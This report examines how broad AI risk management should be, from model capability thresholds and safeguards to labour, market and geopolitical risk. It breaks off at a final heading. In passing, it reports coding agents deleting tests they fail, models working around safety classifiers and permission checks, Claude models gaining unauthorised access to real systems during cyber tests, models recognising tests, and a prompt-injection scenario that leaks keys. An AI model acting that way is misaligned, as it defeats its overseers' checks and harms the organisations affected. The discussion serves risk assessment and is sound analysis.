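# How broad AI risk management should be, from the technical safety of models to economic and geopolitical risk

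## What AI risk management is and where its boundary can be drawn

AI risk management is the work of identifying what damage artificial intelligence could do, judging how likely and how bad that damage would be, and acting to reduce it. Companies that build AI, businesses that use it and governments that supervise both all do this work. Many of the methods come from older fields such as medicine, aviation and nuclear power. People disagree about how much it should cover. Some would limit it to the technology, including what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Others would also include AI's effects on jobs, markets and relations between countries, even when every system works as its builders intended.

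In this report, a model is the trained network, a large file of numbers used to turn an input into an output. A system is the model together with its tools, interface and operating rules, so the same model used in a chat window, a hospital's records software and a share-trading program is part of three systems. A hazard is something that could cause damage, such as a model's ability to write working malware. A harm is damage that has happened, such as a hospital being locked out of its own records. Risk depends on how likely a hazard is to lead to harm. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as a measure that combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences.

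### The steps, and why the first governs the rest

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds five stages common to most risk management standards, though their wording differs. An organisation first plans by setting the scope, the objectives and the criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each event would be, evaluates the results against its criteria, and mitigates the risks that exceed them. Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation continue throughout.

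Suppose a software firm wants to adopt an AI coding agent, a system that takes a task in plain language, reads the firm's code, writes changes, runs them and fixes what breaks. The firm limits the scope of its risk management to the agent's effects on its own products and customers. Its engineers list the dangers they can think of, including faulty code, leaked passwords and deleted data. They test the agent on 200 old tasks, count how often it introduces a serious flaw, and estimate what such a flaw would cost. The rate is higher than the firm will tolerate, so it requires a human to review every change and cuts off the agent's access to the customer database. After launch, someone monitors the logs.

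That is respectable risk management, but it could not have shown the firm whether coding agents will shrink the number of jobs for new programmers. The engineers didn't list that possibility because it lay outside the scope, so nobody estimated or treated the risk. This is why Ziosi and colleagues call planning a key step: it settles which impacts get emphasis, whom the organisation consults, and what will count as success.

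The definition of risk partly determines where the boundary falls. ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the general standard, a coding agent that halves a firm's wage bill may count as an opportunity, since the objectives are the firm's. Under the safety guide, its effect on workers is a risk only if a lost livelihood counts as harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety guide because they want to protect life and physical integrity first. They also set aside responses that do not reduce the harm, such as passing the risk to someone else, as a firm does when it buys insurance.

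Societies and organisations have to decide how much risk is too much, because no definition settles it. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings distinguished risk, which people can measure, from safety, which she described as a social agreement about how much risk is acceptable. NIST similarly leaves each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance, within the law.

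### How NIST sets the scope

The NIST framework is voluntary and applies to any sector. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations set the scope mostly in "map", where they record what a system is for, where it will run, who will use it, and how it might affect individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. They then use this record to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. NIST does not require a fixed order, but it expects most users to map before they measure or manage, and it treats the results of mapping as the basis for both.

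Its chart of potential harms has three groups. Harms to people include damage to a person's rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society at large. Harms to an organisation include disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money and a damaged reputation. Harms to an "ecosystem" include damage to the natural environment and "harm to the global financial system, supply chain, or interrelated systems", as quoted in Vice's *AI Could ‘Harm the Global Financial System, Supply Chain’ US Gov Guidelines*.

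On paper, NIST's framework, the most familiar American one, already reaches far beyond the model. In practice it reaches less far than its chart suggests, because NIST follows ISO 31000 in defining risk management as activities to direct and control *an organisation*. A bank can list a market crash as a harm, but it can control only its own trades. The finance industry's version of the framework fits this reading. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, it keeps NIST's four functions and fills them with 230 controls. The sample that Mondaq summarises for lawyers deals mainly with legal compliance, the choice of outside suppliers and personal data, all of which a single bank can do something about. NIST's chart also has no entry for relations between states.

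Scope can also change for political reasons. According to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework is being revised, and the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If they are removed, an organisation that uses the framework as its checklist would have to identify those subjects itself.

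### Four places to draw the line

The narrowest definition of AI risk management covers only the model. Testers check whether the model behind the coding agent can write malware, whether it refuses when a user asks for some, and whether it slips weaknesses into ordinary code or cheats on a task by deleting the test it was failing. They can test all of this in a laboratory, before any customer has seen the product.

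A wider boundary includes the system in use, where the agent has passwords, permissions and colleagues. The agent may read a web page on which an attacker has hidden instructions, and then send the firm's keys to that attacker. It may wipe a live database because somebody gave it the access to do so. Reviewers who have approved 300 good changes may stop reading the next one closely. None of these dangers exists for the model alone, which has no keys, database access or reviewers. The developer may struggle to foresee them because, as NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) points out, organisations that develop a system often lack information about how others will use it.

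In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the guidance ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure or misuse, not to the model's complexity. It has four tiers, and the same model could fall in the lowest or the highest depending on how it is used. The lowest tier is for uses that a human controls and that expose no customer or financial data. The highest is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money.

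The next boundary includes harm to the economy and society, which the coding agent can cause even when it works perfectly. Firms may hire fewer beginners, and so train fewer of the experts they will need in ten years. One or two suppliers may gain power over everybody who writes software. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, lists both job displacement and an undue concentration of power and economic benefits among AI's potential harms. Researchers often call risk from the widespread use of AI "systemic risk", a phrase that some laws use more narrowly.

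A hypothetical example shows why a firm cannot see this kind of risk from its own position. Suppose any coding agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious hidden flaw into a firm's software, and 10,000 firms use one.

- If the firms use unrelated tools, about ten of them will have the flaw.
- If they all use the same agent, and the flaw comes from a habit of that agent, then 999 times in 1,000 no firm has it, and one time in 1,000 all 10,000 do.

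The average is ten firms in both cases, and every firm that measures its own risk correctly gets the same 0.1%. Only someone who looks at all the firms together can tell a steady trickle of failures from a small chance of a collapse. Finance offers a looser parallel. At the same 2024 workshop, the psychologist Tara Behrend argued that high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell at great speed, created performance goals and pressures that nearly brought down the market. Her claim is a keynote remark rather than a measured finding, but it attributes the problem to incentives in the organisations around the technology.

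The widest boundary includes relations between states. An agent that writes good software could also speed up work on cyberweapons or on the next generation of AI. If one government sees a rival adopt such agents and concludes that it is falling behind, it may urge its own developers to hurry, and they may cut their testing short. The rival may notice and do the same. This danger depends on what each government believes about the other, so neither testing the agent nor studying either country's labour market would reveal it. Risk that arises from competitors' incentives, without any single accident or misuse, is called structural risk.

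Governments also act on AI across borders, and two of their instruments are important to this dispute. The first is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to a foreign place or person. The rule applies to the item being transferred, which in AI is often an advanced chip, because chips supply compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run models.

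A sanction is a government restriction on dealings with a named country, organisation or person, imposed to change or punish conduct. It can forbid a sale to that party that would be lawful to anyone else. Sanctions overlap with export controls, which can also require licences for sales to particular companies. If the coding agent's developer needs foreign chips or has foreign customers, either measure could determine who can use the agent and how soon a rival version appears. Governments disagree about whether such measures are safeguards or a source of AI risk.

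### Three questions that look like one

Arguments about where to draw the boundary often conflate three questions: which risks matter, which of them belong in one process, and who must act on them. A person can consistently take a broad view of the first question and a narrow view of the second. For example, she may think job losses among programmers will be the gravest effect of coding agents, but still not want them handled in the meeting held to assess whether an agent leaks passwords, because the evidence is of a different kind and takes years to arrive. She may also want the labour ministry, rather than the developer, to act on them.

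US agencies have recently tended to fold AI into existing risk management processes. The OCC's guidance places it within the risk categories banks already use instead of creating a separate one. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft in October that would have organisations pool information on cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, AI and other technology, and express all of it in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare. This helps a board decide where to spend, but it works less well for harms to people outside the organisation. For example, a firm that replaces its junior staff with AI without causing a scandal may have nothing to record in those terms, even if the former staff are badly affected.

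Deciding who must act is even harder. NIST holds that everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying a system shares responsibility for it. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how to divide the work. Aiha Nguyen, of the research institute Data & Society, told the National Academies workshop that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and how it is allocated. If she is right, leaving the division open is a choice that favours those who already make the decisions.

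Supporters of a narrow scope want AI risk management to cover only the capabilities, behaviour and safeguards of models and the systems built on them. They want a task that specialists can finish and outsiders can check, with a clear point at which a developer adds protection or stops. Many of them agree that unemployment, monopoly and international rivalry are serious, but they would leave those problems to labour ministries, competition authorities and diplomats, who have the legal powers and training to handle them. They fear that a process that also covered these problems would be slow to catch a dangerous model.

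People who hold the broad position want AI risk management to also cover social, economic and geopolitical causes and effects. In their view, harm comes from how models, firms, workers and governments interact, so a process confined to the technology misses some of the largest harms and some of the reasons technology fails, such as a race that shortens testing. They would involve economists, affected workers and foreign policy specialists. They don't necessarily expect one company to manage all of this, but they want someone to track the risks as a whole, including the side effects of policies that governments adopt in the name of safety.

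## How risk management of a single model works, and the case for stopping there

The narrow frame covers only models and the systems built on them. Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, already practise something close to it. Sixteen of them signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026), and companies have since published frameworks that describe how they look for severe risks. The companies use different terms but follow much the same sequence of steps.

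### From a threat to a release

The developer first chooses which threats to look for. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees consensus on three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by the model.

The next step is to describe how the threat would turn into harm. In Chin's account of CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The hazard leads to the event only if a malicious person uses the model, because the same abilities also serve medical research.

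The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It defines them in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of new weapons.

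Testers then measure the model against the threshold. For some tests they use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Some tests run automatically. Anthropic's tests for CB-2 include designing RNA sequences and predicting how changes to the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, affect its packaging. In other tests, people attempt a long task with the model's help and graders score their work.

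If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds protection, much of it outside the model itself. A classifier, a separate program that screens messages between the user and the model, blocks exchanges that look dangerous. Biologists and security specialists who can prove their identity may apply for wider access.

Classifiers also block a lot of harmless work. If ten out of a million biology conversations are dangerous, a classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless conversations. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

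The developer then decides whether to release the model to everyone, to a few customers, or to nobody. Anthropic released its September flagship as two products built on the same trained network. The public gets Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get Mythos 5.1. Developers make these release decisions themselves, and Anthropic has weakened its earlier promise to pause when safeguards fall short.

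Monitoring continues while a model is in use. Anthropic watched its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The company judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and gave its reasons in the model's *System Card* (2026). On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied the same expanded biological safeguards as on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

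Anthropic based its decision on CB-2 largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The company concluded that these failures limit how far Opus 5.5 could stand in for scarce experts. But it had "some uncertainty" about its judgement of Mythos 5.1, and that uncertainty also applies to Opus 5.5. Comparing a model with the previous one is quick, and sensible when the two are alike. It is less safe over a long series, because if five successive models each improve by 10% on the one before, the fifth is 61% better than the model the series started from.

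The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise from the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams used the model on research tasks, one of them involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report from any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the models saved a great deal of time on plans that probably would not have worked. The time savings are graders' estimates, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working unaided. The blogger agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how many days would have changed that conclusion.

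Anthropic does have a numerical test for a different threat, that models will speed up AI research itself. The test is whether AI has doubled the company's pace of development for a sustained period. Anthropic's internal measures did not show this, and it judged Opus 5.5 to be far from replacing its researchers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the same question before release, using five tasks and access to the model over ten business days. Anthropic called METR's findings consistent with its own. METR cautioned that it worked under an unpaid agreement, that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that the exercise was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

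Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive cyber capabilities. But when it tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. Customers therefore depend heavily on those safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

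The last finding concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from it as low, up from "very low" until that summer. The company changed the rating after incidents in its own testing programme. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The process worked in that staff reviewed the records, found the breaches and revised the estimate, but the breaches happened during tests that were supposed to reduce the risk.

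### What developers add to the list and take off it

The industry's consensus on three threats is less settled than it looks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the original 2023 categories, from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its tests for severe risks. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new version of the framework also set conditions for tracking a risk. Among other things, the company had to be able to measure the risk, and the harm had to be severe and either sudden or irreversible. Severe harm meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow decline in the quality of public debate would be unlikely to meet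 those conditions, however bad it became.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind by contrast added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists the same risk. Two leading developers with similar technology thus disagreed in the same year about whether the risk management process should cover a model's influence on people.

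Anthropic's experience shows why OpenAI might have hesitated. The company tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, and the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones and because the targets were simulated people. That reading is honest, but it left the company unable to tell whether the score reflected a real danger.

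Developers can change the scope less visibly by redrawing a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updates to two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that the weapons threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people who want such weapons, and is now only whether it could substitute for scarce human experts. He called the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and thought "clarification", the system card's term for the change, described it poorly. Anthropic argues that scarce talent is the bottleneck, which would make the new threshold a better test of the risk. But if attackers also lack time, or patience with the literature, a model could remove a real obstacle without reaching the threshold.

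### Two governments narrow their institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. In February Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The stated purpose was to protect citizens and national security, and so give the public the confidence to adopt AI.

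In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute, which sits within NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and said innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. The centre was to study "demonstrable" risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess adversaries' AI systems, follow international competition, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

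Only the British change simply narrowed the scope of the work, because the American centre dropped social questions but added geopolitical ones. Its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, covered performance, cost and security, and also how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

### The case for stopping at the model

Defenders of the narrow frame point out that somebody can act on its findings. If Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2, Anthropic could have withheld the model or tightened its safeguards, and would clearly have been to blame if it did neither. No developer has comparable control over unemployment or an arms race.

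The problem is that the developer judges its own product. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, writes its own thresholds, and earns money when it decides that a model has not crossed them. In a dispute over Mythos 5.2, thezvi reported that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. He argued that the company could not then be confident that the model fell below its threshold for automated research. The estimate does not settle the dispute, because it concerned a different internal model, though he considered that model reasonably close to the released one. Still, outsiders could have the argument because Anthropic had named a doubling as its yardstick. There is no such figure for CB-2, so they can check much less. The developer's bias is not a reason to extend risk management beyond models, though,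 because an independent regulator with access to the tests could correct it.

Expertise is another reason to limit risk management to single models. Virologists can judge a laboratory protocol, and security researchers can try to break a safeguard. Anthropic already brings in such help from outside, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a firm called Frontier Design. Asking these people to forecast wages would waste their time. But labour economists and competition lawyers could study the broader risks, and their fields are older than AI testing. The argument shows that different specialists should do different work, but it doesn't rule out bringing their findings together.

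Severity is another reason to keep the scope narrow. A weapon that could kill thousands seems to deserve attention before almost anything else, and reviewers' attention is limited. Jackson and colleagues point to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks so large and varied that many of its entries overlap. Release reviewers who had to work through such a catalogue in a few weeks would spend less time on weapons or check every entry superficially, which would weaken the tests with the least room for error.

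The severity argument provides a sound rule for ordering work, but it does not establish that the gravest harms all come from a model's own abilities. Chin's list of six catastrophic risks includes environmental and geopolitical ones because people increasingly regard them as credible, and a war that began with a race for AI could kill far more people than a chemical attack. Ranking harms by sudden mass death can also lead a team to overlook other damage. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on its predecessor in handling requests about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. One model's scores cannot show that priorities caused the difference, but a team with thresholds only for catastrophe would have little formal reason to delay a release over the decline.

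Some supporters also want to keep technical bodies out of political disputes. If a laboratory reports that a model can help make nerve gas, every party will probably listen. If the same laboratory also reports on bias or misinformation, half its audience may stop trusting its findings on nerve gas. Events in 2025 give this worry some support. Ministers in both countries kept weapons and cyberattacks on the agenda while turning against more contested subjects, and the White House told NIST to drop misinformation from its risk framework. Narrow technical work may even let rival governments cooperate when they agree on little else.

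The same events suggest that a narrow remit gives a technical body limited protection from politics. The decisions to leave bias out and to have the American centre watch foreign competitors were both political. A government that wants a technical body to serve its policy can give it a narrow task as easily as a broad one. Independence in hiring, funding and publication would probably protect the body better, and it could have that independence with either a narrow or a broad remit.

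### How much the tests can establish

Most of the other considerations depend on testability. Chin classifies the CBRN threat as linear, meaning that misuse leads to harm without feedback loops, and traditional risk management suits threats of that kind. A tester can give a model to a novice and see what the novice achieves, but nobody can run a country's labour market both with and without AI to compare the results.

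The tester, however, measures capability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a capability as a source of risk, and a capability score as an input to a risk estimate rather than the estimate itself. It defines risk modelling as mapping the steps from hazard to harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each path would be. It finds that public attempts at estimation mostly stop at measuring what the model can do.

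A hypothetical calculation shows how much that leaves out. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a known chemical weapon, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success kills 50 people.

- Without AI, the expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 50, or 5 deaths a year.
- If a model triples every group's chance of success, the toll rises to 15.
- If safeguards deny that help to nine groups out of ten, the toll falls to (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.03) × 50, or 6. The model with its safeguards adds one expected death a year.

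Capability tests help estimate the tripling, and attempts to break the safeguards help estimate the nine-in-ten figure, but neither helps estimate the number of groups. If there are 100 groups instead of ten, the same model with the same test results adds ten deaths a year.

Older industries do fill in the whole calculation. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor disaster down into smaller events, such as a failed component or an operator's mistake, gave each a probability, and combined these to estimate the probability of the disaster. The method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail. They can't do this for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting, and the model's errors can look like sound answers.

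Twenty-two experts discussed how to adapt these methods at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what the state of the art is, although the EU's code calls for developers to use it. They also find that most work on catastrophic AI risk is qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare their importance. This weakens the severity argument, which depends on such comparisons. Ziosi and colleagues add that emerging safety practices for frontier models often do not match established risk management standards and may undermine them.

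Developers often state risk in words rather than numbers. In its August risk report, Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment of a kind it has not detected is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How strongly the four claims together support the conclusion depends on how likely they are to all be wrong at once. Suppose each line of evidence would miss a badly misaligned model one time in four. If the misses are independent, all four would miss it one time in 256, but if they share a cause, such as the model recognising when it is being tested, all four could miss it one time in four. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy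 tests were fully saturated, meaning that they could no longer register improvement, and that the company was going on "vibes".

The broad approach doesn't offer a better way to calculate risk. Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and algorithmic bias out of their study, though they think some of their questions about method may also apply there. A developer can at least repeat a weapons test on a model, improve it, and let an outsider check the result. The narrow approach therefore still has an advantage in evidence, though a smaller one than its supporters tend to claim.

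Touzet and colleagues sketch one possible arrangement, in which regulators require developers to model complete scenarios, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with preset risk limits. They leave the choice of institutions and limits to policymakers. A developer would need information that its own tests cannot supply to model complete scenarios, even for a single AI model and a single weapon. Touzet and colleagues note that capability-based analyses often omit how attackers behave and which targets they choose, and both depend on conditions outside the laboratory.

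## Why a model that passes its tests can still cause harm in use

A test shows how a model behaves in the setting that the testers chose. Businesses then use the model in other settings, where they connect it to tools, give it passwords, decide who checks its output, and reward their staff for speed or for care. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that such choices can make a well-behaved model harmful. One of his examples is the software that selects posts for social media users. It holds people's attention, as its engineers intended, and in doing so has amplified polarisation and misinformation. Terren blames the platforms' incentive to put attention before everything else. On this view, safety depends on the model, tools, people and organisation together.

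Terren's other example is weaker. A hiring tool ranked applicants lower if they had attended women's colleges, because it had learned from biased past decisions. Terren treats the tool as technically sound and blames the way employers used it. But a tester could have caught the problem before any employer bought the tool, by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the college. Some harm in use happens because testers checked too little, so the case for looking beyond the model depends on harm that even a thorough test would miss.

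### Requests whose danger lies elsewhere

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing as its main example of how a model that passes its tests can still cause harm. In phishing, a criminal emails someone a link or attachment that does damage when opened. The criminal asks a model for a polite message telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that she should open the attached file. The model writes an ordinary office email, and the criminal later adds the dangerous attachment, which the model never sees. To avoid helping him, the model would have to refuse to write such emails for anyone, including a marketing department.

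The two computer scientists find the same problem in propaganda. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had about 50 times the effect of false material. A propagandist can therefore use even a model that never writes a false sentence, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be placed where attackers use the output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past requests, hundreds of which together reveal more about the user's intent than any single one. They still want experts to attack models, mainly to warn society of what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to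 lead that work, because a developer that discovers an attack it can't prevent would have to admit it was knowingly releasing the means to carry it out.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. Even within misuse, they make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first made another for non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured had consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthwhile, though they don't think the same of blocking all emails. Their correction suggests a more useful rule than their title does. A model can be the right place to act even when it can't distinguish good requests from bad ones, as long as the loss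 from refusing both is small enough.

Whether a safeguard is worth its drawbacks can change. In 2024 they argued that information about biological weapons was already easy to find, that the laboratory work was the hard part, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping. As its models have grown more capable, Anthropic has accepted some of those refusals by blocking some biology requests. Its vetting of specialists supplies some of the context that the model lacks.

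The phishing argument also depends on the model being shown only part of the crime. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends both has access to the evidence, and it is fair to expect its developer to make it refuse. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts.

### Hazards, harms and levees

When harm depends on several conditions together, reducing one hazard may do little good. Nearly 1,400 people died as a result of Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The broken levees around New Orleans were the obvious hazard, and the authorities later spent $14.5 billion on a flood control system. But weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure elsewhere also contributed to the deaths. Better levees don't fix those problems, so residents could still be in serious danger if water came over the top.

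The comparison with Katrina has a weakness, because much of New Orleans would have stayed dry if the levees had held, whatever the state of its public services. When several conditions together produce a disaster, removing any one of them may prevent it, and the best one to remove depends on what the fix costs and how reliably it will hold. Katrina is a good argument against relying on a single barrier, but it doesn't show that money for the levees would have been better spent elsewhere.

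A developer may train its model to refuse certain requests, an app maker may add a filter, and a platform may tighten its terms of use. Each can show that its own part has improved without anyone checking whether fewer people are being hurt. Suppose ten image generators each produce 1,000 abusive images a month, and nine of them start to block requests for such images. If users take 80% of the blocked requests to the tenth, it will produce 8,200 abusive images a month. Nine of the ten models then pass their tests, but the total number of abusive images has fallen by only 18%.

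People could also act at other points to prevent harm. One example is image-based sexual abuse, which means making or sharing intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. Training data may contain real images of this kind. Companies that assemble datasets can check them against databases of known images kept by organisations such as StopNCII, which work directly with victims. Removing the matches from a dataset benefits every model trained on it. Developers can also filter what their models produce, and they are well placed to do so because the image is itself the harm. They still need outside help to define what counts as abuse, since no detector can determine whether the subject consented.

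Other companies control what happens after someone has made an image. In 2024 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from several of them:

- GitHub, where programmers share code, would prohibit software designed or promoted for making fake intimate images.
- Payment companies would help to detect and limit services to businesses that produce or publish abusive images.
- Microsoft would run a pilot to remove copies of images reported by victims from Bing's search results.

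In 2022, Congress also passed a law that lets victims sue people who disclose their intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed in 2025, targets people who knowingly publish such images, real or fake, and requires platforms to remove them when notified.

In the example of the ten generators, halving the number of people who see each image on search engines and platforms would reduce the harm from all ten, including the one whose developer refuses to cooperate. This is the main attraction of acting beyond the model, but there is less evidence that it works, because a promise or a pilot doesn't establish that fewer images circulate.

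### When one fix at the model is cheaper

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some interventions belong at the model and others at the system or where it is used, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. One way to decide where an intervention belongs is to compare the resources each option would take. Acting in many places takes a lot of resources, and some of the people who would have to act will not bother.

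Suppose a coding agent tends to delete tests that its code fails. If 10,000 firms use it and each spends 20 hours building a check, the total is 200,000 hours. The developer might train the behaviour out in 5,000 hours, which would also protect firms that had never noticed the problem. Fixing the model takes less work here because hardly any customer wants the behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to outputs with almost no legitimate use, such as child sexual abuse material, and to outputs that developers can ban with little loss, such as nude images. It also applies to help with weapons that could kill thousands, as long as only a few developers have models capable of giving it. A single failure of later defences could allow such an attack. The reasoning doesn't apply to phishing emails, students' homework or slanted summaries of true stories, because the developer would have to block a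 lot of ordinary work to stop a little abuse.

Safety measures applied to models also become less effective as more companies build capable models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes it less feasible to control which systems exist and how they spread. They propose adaptation as a complement, meaning measures to reduce the harm that follows once a given ability has spread to a given extent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. A defence that relies on restricting a few companies could therefore fail if somebody found a cheaper way to train a model. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to spread defences across society, using measures that would also help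 against attackers who don't use AI. Examples include screening orders for synthetic biology products and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that governments have so far done little of it. They also admitted in their 2024 essay that defences beyond the model place a heavy burden on everyone else. For instance, people must relearn how to judge whether a video is real, because they can no longer rely on how realistic it looks. These concessions strengthen the case for some control at the model. A hospital that nobody has helped to defend benefits if the release of a model that can find its weaknesses is delayed by a few months, but it benefits much less if nobody uses that time to repair them.

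Aviation regulators act at several points at once. As Lawfare points out, the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, while other rules cover who may fly it, how crews maintain it and where it can land. This doesn't mean every AI product needs rules at every stage. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that policies are likely to work better the more precisely policymakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. "Misuse of AI" is too vague to assign to anyone, but it is much easier to list who could stop an app that turns photographs of classmates into nudes and charges by credit card.

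### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

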